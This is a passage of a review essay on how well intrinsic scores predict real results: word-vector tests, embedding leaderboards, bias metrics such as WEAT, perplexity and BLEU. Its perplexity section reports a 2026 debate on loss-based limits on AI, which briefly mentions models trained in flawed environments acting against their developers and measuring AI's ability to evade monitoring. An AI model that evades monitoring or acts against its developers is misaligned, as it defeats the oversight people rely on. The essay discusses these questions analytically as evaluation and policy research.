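| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

All the scores correlate positively with the first three tasks, which depend on meaning, and the two QVEC scores are clearly the best predictors of metaphor and sentiment results. None of the scores correlates significantly with part-of-speech tagging, since with 21 sets a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to differ significantly from zero.

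These results also directly test whether the findings of Chiu and colleagues hold across models, since the 21 sets come from 11 models, while theirs came from one model with nine window sizes. The correlation between SimLex-999 and part-of-speech tagging was 0.98 in their study but is 0.20 here. For parsing, WordSim-353 is the better predictor, and SimLex-999 has a slightly negative correlation. The success of SimLex-999 in their study seems to have been specific to the choice of window size.

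There is reason for caution about the QVEC figures too. Five of the 11 models appear three times each, from separate training runs, so there are fewer than 21 independent cases. The choice of 300 numbers per word is also favourable, since the rank correlation between QVEC and sentiment was 0.78 at that length but 0.32 with 50 numbers and 0.60 with 1,000.

### Sixty sets of vectors and eight tasks

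Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) made the widest comparison, in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They tested 60 sets of vectors on eight tasks. The sets combined three training methods, five vector lengths and four definitions of context. Three of the tasks were those Chiu and colleagues had used. The other five were classifying the relation between two nouns, separating subjective from objective sentences, judging the sentiment of sentences and of full reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

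The similarity and analogy scores, this time including SimLex-999, had low correlations with the three tagging tasks but correlated positively with all five of the other tasks. (Rogers and colleagues show the coefficients as colours in a chart, so exact figures are hard to give.) Earlier the same year, Bakarov had listed the lack of correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic scores among the field's main problems. That lack of correlation now seemed more specific to tagging, which earlier studies had tested heavily.

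To find out why, Rogers and colleagues sampled 908 words, collected the words closest to each one (its neighbours) in every set of vectors, and used dictionaries and other resources to measure 21 properties, such as how many neighbours were synonyms. Vectors whose neighbours shared a word's part of speech, grammatical form or derivation did well on tagging. Vectors whose neighbours were related in meaning did well on the other tasks and on the similarity lists. So the intrinsic tests predicted performance on tasks that relied on the same information as the tests.

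Having these properties does not guarantee that vectors will work well. In one comparison, GloVe scored higher than skip-gram for neighbours with the same part of speech (35.5 against 31.7), but it was 4 points worse at part-of-speech tagging and 12 points worse at chunking. Having many misspelled words as neighbours also correlated with better results on every task, presumably as a side effect of something else. Rogers and colleagues also warn that two training runs of the same method can produce quite different neighbours, and that most studies train each model only once.

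### From word vectors to leaderboards

Lists of isolated word pairs are poorly suited to testing pretrained language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models compute a word's vector afresh in each sentence, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". Later models produce a text embedding, a single vector for a whole sentence or passage, which search engines use to find passages close to a query. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmarks changed over the same period, from early tests of sentence similarity to large collections of tasks. The dominant collection is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers retrieval, classification, clustering and sentence similarity, and ranks models on a public leaderboard.

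Researchers had mostly followed the advice to test on real tasks. But the average score over the collection of tasks is only another proxy for anyone whose own task is not in it.

The average MTEB score may not measure any one thing. A factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found six separate abilities behind the MTEB results. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) recomputed the rankings with different selections of datasets and 15 ways of combining scores, and only a few models stayed near the top throughout. Five of the nine English clustering datasets ranked models so similarly that a plain average in effect counts one result five times.

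Rankings can also change a lot on a new kind of task. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) compared models on MTEB and on tasks where the embedding has to follow an instruction, such as grouping texts by a stated criterion. The top model on MTEB came 18th on the instruction tasks. The top model on the instruction tasks, which its makers had trained for them, came 20th on MTEB. According to *SHELF* (2026), results on FinMTEB, a benchmark of financial texts, also showed that a model's general rank does not reliably predict its rank on finance tasks.

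Zhao and colleagues tested how well 30 models searched the kinds of memory an AI agent might keep, such as past conversations and descriptions of tools. They compared the results with the same models' scores on MTEB's retrieval tasks, using the same metric for both. The rank correlation was 0.26 overall. It reached 0.60 for procedural memory, which covers tools and past experience with tasks, but was 0.16 or less for the other three types. One of those three, "semantic memory", mostly involves finding the right paragraph in a paper, report or book. That is close to ordinary retrieval, so a difference in the type of task can't easily explain the low correlation.

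One possible reason is that models have become fitted to the public test sets. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) points out that embedding models now learn from so much of the web that test data can end up in their training data by accident. RTEB, a newer retrieval benchmark, therefore scores models on both public and private datasets and treats a large gap between the two as a sign of overfitting. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) instead makes existing datasets more difficult. On one set of banking questions, two models scored 92.0 and 92.3 on the original data but 79.6 and 87.6 on the harder version.

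A leaderboard can still separate strong models from weak ones. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark, distinguished its top model from 87 of the other 92, but not from the five closest to it, which are the models a buyer would probably be choosing between.

Recent work has also found disagreement between similarity scores and task results. In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings*, Barančíková and Bojar (2025) scored eight pretrained models on sentence similarity, then fine-tuned each one to judge the quality of English-to-Czech translations. Unlike Chiu and colleagues, they let this training change the models themselves. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between similarity score and agreement with human judgements of individual translations in 2022 is about ρ = −0.56, meaning that models with higher similarity scores tended to agree less with the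 human judgements.

XLM-R came last on similarity, behind even a model with random weights, because it gave almost any two sentences nearly identical vectors. After fine-tuning, it was one of the best judges, while SimCSE, which had come first on similarity, was among the worst. Size may explain part of this, since XLM-R is large and SimCSE was the smallest model in the group, but the similarity test did not measure how much a model could gain from further training.

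Researchers have begun to look for quick-to-compute scores that predict MTEB results, much as QVEC was meant to predict task results. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, measured how far paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, share the same nearest neighbours. Across 25 models, measures of this kind correlated at up to 0.97 with scores on the matching MTEB task. A score in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) that needs no labelled data had an average correlation of 0.64 over 30 tasks. Both could save a developer a lot of computing, but they predict benchmark results, which are themselves a proxy for how well a model works in applications.

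Some of the evidence closest to actual use comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using passages found by a search component. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the questions, the candidate passages and the language model fixed, and varied only which passages the model received and in what order. The standard relevance score, which rewards ranking relevant passages high, did not reliably predict the quality of the answers. Its predictions were worse when the model could receive five passages than when it received one.

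*Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports a better result for scores based on "nuggets", the individual facts that a good answer should contain. These scores reliably predicted answer quality, especially when the search and the answer had the same goal. The link was weaker in more complex systems, such as those that search several times before answering. Nugget scores probably did better than relevance scores because they account for repetition. Five passages that state the same fact can each count as relevant, but they give the model only one fact to use.

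## Do bias scores computed on word vectors predict biased behaviour?

Bias scores computed on word vectors have mostly failed to predict biased behaviour. The clearest exceptions occur when the score and the application involve the same stereotype and nearly the same words.

These scores were an early case of using an intrinsic score as a proxy for harm instead of performance. If word vectors place "doctor" near "man" and "nurse" near "woman", a program that uses them to sort job applications might treat men and women differently. Researchers therefore scored vectors for bias, found ways to lower the score, and assumed that programs using the vectors would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier study confirming this assumption.

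### The Word Embedding Association Test

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the most widely used score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test of how readily people associate, say, male names with careers. They wanted to show that word vectors contain similar associations. Other researchers later used it to predict how applications would behave.

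WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In one version, X has eight mathematics words, Y has eight arts words, A has eight male words like "he" and "brother", and B has eight female words. The first step is to compute, for each target word w, how much closer it is to the male words than to the female ones:

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

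The effect size d then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words).

Here is an invented example with two target words per list:

| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| math | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| algebra | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
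| dance | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The mathematics words average 0.08 and the arts words −0.06, a gap of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.073, so d is about 1.9. With lists of equal length, d can't exceed 2.

A permutation test checks how often a random regrouping of the target words gives a gap at least this large. There are six ways to choose which two of the four words go in X, and only the original choice gives a gap of 0.14, so p is 1/6. When the lists are short, then, even a nearly maximal effect size can be compatible with chance.

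The effect size d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also recommends caution, because Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Pushing the bias up and down

To test whether WEAT scores track biased behaviour, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made many sets of word vectors with different amounts of bias. They removed some stereotypical sentences from the training text, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to lower the bias, or anti-stereotypical ones to raise it. They also adjusted finished vectors, moving "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper" to lower the bias, or the reverse to raise it.

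They did this for word2vec and for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, and then trained two kinds of application on the vectors. The first was a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The answer is the physician whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", so a system is biased to the extent that it does better on the stereotypical version. The second detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and they measured its bias as the gap in precision or recall between tweets aimed at different groups.

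Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no correlation between WEAT scores, which measure bias in word vectors, and biased behaviour that held in all conditions. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the system used word2vec, but no significant correlation when it used fastText. For English hate speech detection, they found no overall relationship. The gap in recall between groups rose with WEAT when they altered finished vectors and fell with WEAT when they altered the training text. For Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition, and bias against migrants showed one only in a narrow condition, which they attributed to noise.

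The test itself also had a problem in Spanish. In the existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *novela*. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the translated test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to write new word lists before they could run the test.

### Matching the word lists to the task

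A bias score computed from words for school subjects may be the wrong one for a task about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024) raised this objection in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors, but took WEAT's word lists from the test data. For WinoBias, the targets were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attributes were "he", "him", "she" and "her".

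With these lists, the rank correlation between WEAT and coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. The mismatch therefore seems to explain much of the earlier negative result for coreference, but not the result for hate speech, where correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched lists.

Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias is unusually close to WEAT, since both concern which occupation goes with which pronoun, while a tweet can contain hateful words without being hate speech. Their high correlations also come from vectors whose bias they had altered using an expanded version of the same matched lists. The result is good evidence that moving "secretary" closer to "she" changes both scores, but weaker evidence that WEAT would correctly rank unaltered vectors. When the WEAT score was zero, meaning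 it measured no bias, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1.

### Lowering the score without removing the bias

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that had greatly reduced a simpler bias score, the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction (the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she"). Hard-Debiased (2016) removes each neutral word's component along a gender direction. GN-GloVe (2018) trains new vectors that concentrate gender in one number, which users can then drop.

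Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the most biased original scores, half male and half female, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without any gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on either test.

| Vectors | Clusters matching gender, % | Classifier accuracy, % |
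|---|---|---|
| Original word2vec | 99.9 | 98.25 |
| Hard-Debiased | 92.5 | 88.88 |
| Original GloVe | 100 | 98.65 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6 | 96.53 |

Much of the stereotype survives because removing the gender direction can leave the similarity between stereotyped words almost unchanged. Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.60, and a component of 0.20 each along the gender direction. Removing those components subtracts 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 from the dot product. After rescaling both vectors to length 1, the cosine is 0.56/0.96, or about 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still almost as close to "receptionist" as before, and a program can infer the stereotype from such neighbours.

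Before debiasing, the gender direction was a good indicator of bias because it correlated with many other differences between the vectors. Both methods changed the indicator directly but left most of those other differences in place, so a low score was no longer good evidence of low bias. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening résumés could pick up the remaining cues, but they did not test any application.

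This weakness does not explain the negative results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who avoided such methods and checked that their own changed which words clustered together.

### Language models that read whole sentences

In models like BERT, a word's vector depends on its sentence, so a tester has to choose a sentence as well as a word. Many scores use templates such as "He is a ...", which testers assume to be neutral. In their survey *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that results depended heavily on the template, the word lists and which internal vector represented the word. They recommend testing fairness in applications and avoiding scores based on embeddings.

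Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared bias scores with behaviour across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022). The scores included CEAT, which adapts WEAT to vectors that depend on context, and a score based on the probabilities that a model gives to words in templates. They correlated these two scores with four measures of toxicity or sentiment in applications, separately for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

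Matching the intrinsic measure to the extrinsic one also helped here, but less consistently. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That correlation was computed on only 12 models, because the others were unsuited to generating text. For race, the correlation was 0.41 after the same change.

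The behavioural measures were also unreliable. A classifier labelled 4.6% of GPT-2's sentences negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random. Some of the weak correlations may therefore reflect noise in these measures.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) got better results with a different intrinsic measure, based on how easily a probe could extract gender from a model's internal vectors. They trained many copies of the language model RoBERTa on ordinary or debiased data. For coreference, extractability explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 25% for CEAT. For predicting a person's occupation from a biography, it explained 35% of the variation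 in one bias measure and less in all the others.

Orgad and colleagues then froze each occupation model's internal vectors and retrained only the final layer, which turns them into a prediction, on the original biased data. The last two columns show how strongly a profession's share of women correlates with the model's accuracy gap between women and men in that profession:

| Change to the first training data | Gender extractability | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
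|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Remove names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Drop biographies to balance each profession | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Repeat biographies to balance each profession | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Dropping biographies seemed to work best, but most of the bias came back because the final layer had learned to ignore gender information that was still in the vectors. This risk was visible in the extractability score but not in the first behavioural test. The score's absolute value is hard to interpret, though, since a RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the ordinary trained model.

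How well extractability predicted behaviour also depended on the dataset it was measured on. Orgad and colleagues had measured both on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison for one task but measured extractability on WinoBias, extractability explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

Internal associations can still affect behaviour. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), changing the bias in an older language model's input vectors changed its bias in a downstream task. But an association need not produce unequal treatment. A model can link nursing with women and still recognise male and female nurses equally well. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023), Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argue that association bias and unequal treatment can be completely independent, and report no correlation between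 them across widely used language models.

### Chat models

The usual short test of bias in a chat model is to give it an unfinished sentence and see which next word is more likely. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) gave nine models fragments like "accountant is" for 40 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. They then counted the pronouns the models used for people in the same occupations when writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners.

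Scores on the short test had no significant correlation with bias in the longer texts, and choosing the least biased model by the short test worked no better than chance. In the 2024 version of the study, the middle of three sizes of Llama 2 looked least biased on all three standard measures. But on three measures in each of three kinds of writing, it was the least biased in only two of nine cases, fewer than the three expected by chance. Bias in one kind of writing also did little to predict bias in another, so the results of even a realistic test may not apply to a different use.

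*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight chat models on Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. When required to divide 100 points among levels of social status, seven models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

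For five of the eight models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold fixed in advance for an effect that matters. The results for the other three were less precise, but none showed a large advantage. Across all eight, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on decisions also varied very little, which left almost no differences to predict. Gemini's results are stronger evidence, because they show that a model can have a very large association and almost no effect on decisions, at least when each applicant's qualifications are clearly stated.

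Other work has found closer links between bias scores and behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports weak correlations when developers fine-tune a model for a task, but stronger ones in summarisation and when developers only prompt the model. The correlation may be stronger with prompting because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to studies that measured bias one way inside the model and another way in its behaviour, and proposes using the same measure for both.

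The most favourable recent result comes from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), which introduces BiasLens, a score computed from a model's internal representations of concepts. On two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, BiasLens correlated positively with every behavioural measure tested, and almost perfectly with one. Each correlation was calculated within a single model, so the results suggest that BiasLens could help a developer find the concepts on which a model is most biased. Testing whether it can identify the less biased of two models, the task on which the short tests failed, would require a comparison across models.

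## Have perplexity and translation scores been better guides?

Perplexity and BLEU have been better guides than most scores for word vectors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Both helped researchers make progress for years, and both work best for comparing systems of the same kind. Perplexity's shortcomings now matter outside research too, because in November 2026 OpenAI proposed it as a basis for agreed limits on the most powerful AI models.

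### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative natural logs are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.16. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. Developers often quote the average of the negative logs instead and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or just loss. It ranks models in the same order as perplexity.

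Comparing perplexity between models needs some care, because models divide text into tokens differently. A second model might treat "sat down" as one token and give it a probability of 0.08, which is 0.1 × 0.8. Its predictions are just as good, but the same total is now divided by three tokens instead of four, so the perplexity rises to 4.64. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

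### Speech recognition errors

Perplexity was long the standard score for the language models inside speech recognisers, because a developer could compute it without running a recogniser. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, built more than thirty language models and compared their perplexity with the word error rate of a recogniser that used them. Perplexity tracked errors very well among n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, as long as their training text came from the same domain as the test. It tracked errors less well when the comparison included other types of model.

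One weakness of perplexity is that it depends only on the probability of the correct word, while a speech recogniser has to choose between that word and others that sound like it. Suppose a speaker says "beach", and a new language model raises the probability of "beach" from 0.02 to 0.03 but that of "peach" from 0.01 to 0.05. Perplexity improves, but the recogniser becomes more likely to write "peach".

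Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tried to improve on perplexity by using information it ignores and by simulating a speech recogniser's mistakes. Their new measures predicted word error rate better than perplexity did on the mixed set of models, but they concluded that none of the measures, old or new, was accurate enough to be an effective tool.

### From training loss to task results

Developers of large language models rely on the same score. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and track its loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow. A developer can therefore train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. Forecasting what the larger model will be able to do is much less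 reliable, because the developer must also predict task results from the loss.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as models improved at prediction. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the pattern completely.

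Multiple-choice tests can have the same problem as the "beach" and "peach" example. Accuracy depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one, but the loss on ordinary text gives little information about the wrong options' probabilities.

Further training can also change a model in ways that pretraining scores don't measure. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from different points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

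Krajewski, Shidani, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about forecasting. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to model size, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. This method extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because the errors from those two steps compound. So task results may be more predictable than Lourie, Hu and Cho's figure suggests, but loss may not be the best predictor of them.

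### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

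Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They also referred to perplexity as a way to measure progress. In a commentary on the piece, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

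Pachocki's main argument is that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If that is right, a measure of prediction should track something more basic than any list of tasks does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

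OpenAI published figures in support. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity on the company's main evaluation dataset was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68.

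In the same figures, perplexity was a poor guide for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress then came from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit in advance.

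### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, whose 2020 paper did much to establish loss as a forecasting tool, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

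The most direct is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and training rewards its successes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's capability scores for four OpenAI models, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
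|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

The capability score is also a proxy. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* describes it as Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25, and the scores of all the models on its chart shifted slightly, but too little to close the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

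Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text with a Z in it. An auditor would easily catch that, but subtler changes, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective, might be hard even to classify as cheating.

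The third objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow AI progress and still make models less safe.

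Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged: the scores are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to specific abilities, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The two sides disagree mostly about how much the third problem matters.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. If it carried over to the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, especially once a limit gave companies a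 reason to concentrate on whatever it didn't cover.

Halving the speed could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party applies it, because a limit that misses post-training is incomplete but not harmful. They worry more about "overhang", their term for improvements that companies discover but do not use. Capabilities could jump if someone leaked those improvements or a company abandoned the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

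The alternatives also have gaps. A limit on computing power does not account for improvements in efficiency, and Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan prefers to keep loss as one measure and add three others: overall capability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the risks that a limit is meant to control, but they are harder to define and measure than loss.

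### BLEU and its blind spots

Translation researchers have over twenty years of experience with a convenient score that everybody tries to raise. Papineni, Roukos, Ward and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *BLEU*. The program counts what share of a translation's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a human reference translation. It then combines the four shares p₁ to p₄:

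BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP penalizes a translation for leaving things out. It is exp(1 − r/c) when the translation's length c is less than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

Take the reference "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and two candidate translations:

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet on Monday | 6/6 | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
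| the committee will not meet again on Monday morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |

The second candidate means the opposite of the reference but gets the higher score. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, where such errors partly cancel out. BLEU let developers check a change to their system in minutes without hiring judges.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) examines how well that worked, using 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, giving developers of translation systems quick diagnostic feedback, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of language generation or testing scientific hypotheses. Most of the human evaluations were ratings of quality, so Belz's objection applies here too. Even a high correlation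 does not show that a better score makes a translation more useful to its readers.

Like perplexity, BLEU could mislead when used to compare different kinds of system. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, describe a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. People had edited that entry's output, which improved the English without necessarily bringing it closer to the wording of the reference translation.

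### How one bad system can rescue a metric

Even the correlations that made BLEU look good may be too generous. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed that a few very weak systems can inflate them, as the 50-number GloVe vectors did in the comparison of analogy and tagging scores. Here is an invented example:

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 71 |
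| B | 31 | 74 |
| C | 32 | 70 |
| D | 33 | 73 |
| E | 34 | 72 |
| F | 15 | 50 |

Across all six systems, the Pearson correlation is 0.97. Without F, it is 0.10.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for such outliers in data from a 2019 translation competition. They divided each system's distance from the median human rating by 1.483 times the median of those distances, then removed any system with a result above 2.5. (F's value is 9.7, and no other system in the table exceeds 1.2.) Several metrics that had looked excellent then lost much of their correlation with human ratings.

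Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn also compared differences in BLEU between pairs of systems with human judgments. Researchers often presented a gain of one or two points as progress, but human judges confirmed such gains only about half the time. They advised researchers to replace BLEU with better metrics, and not to draw important conclusions from small differences in any automatic score without human evaluation.

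### What translation researchers use now

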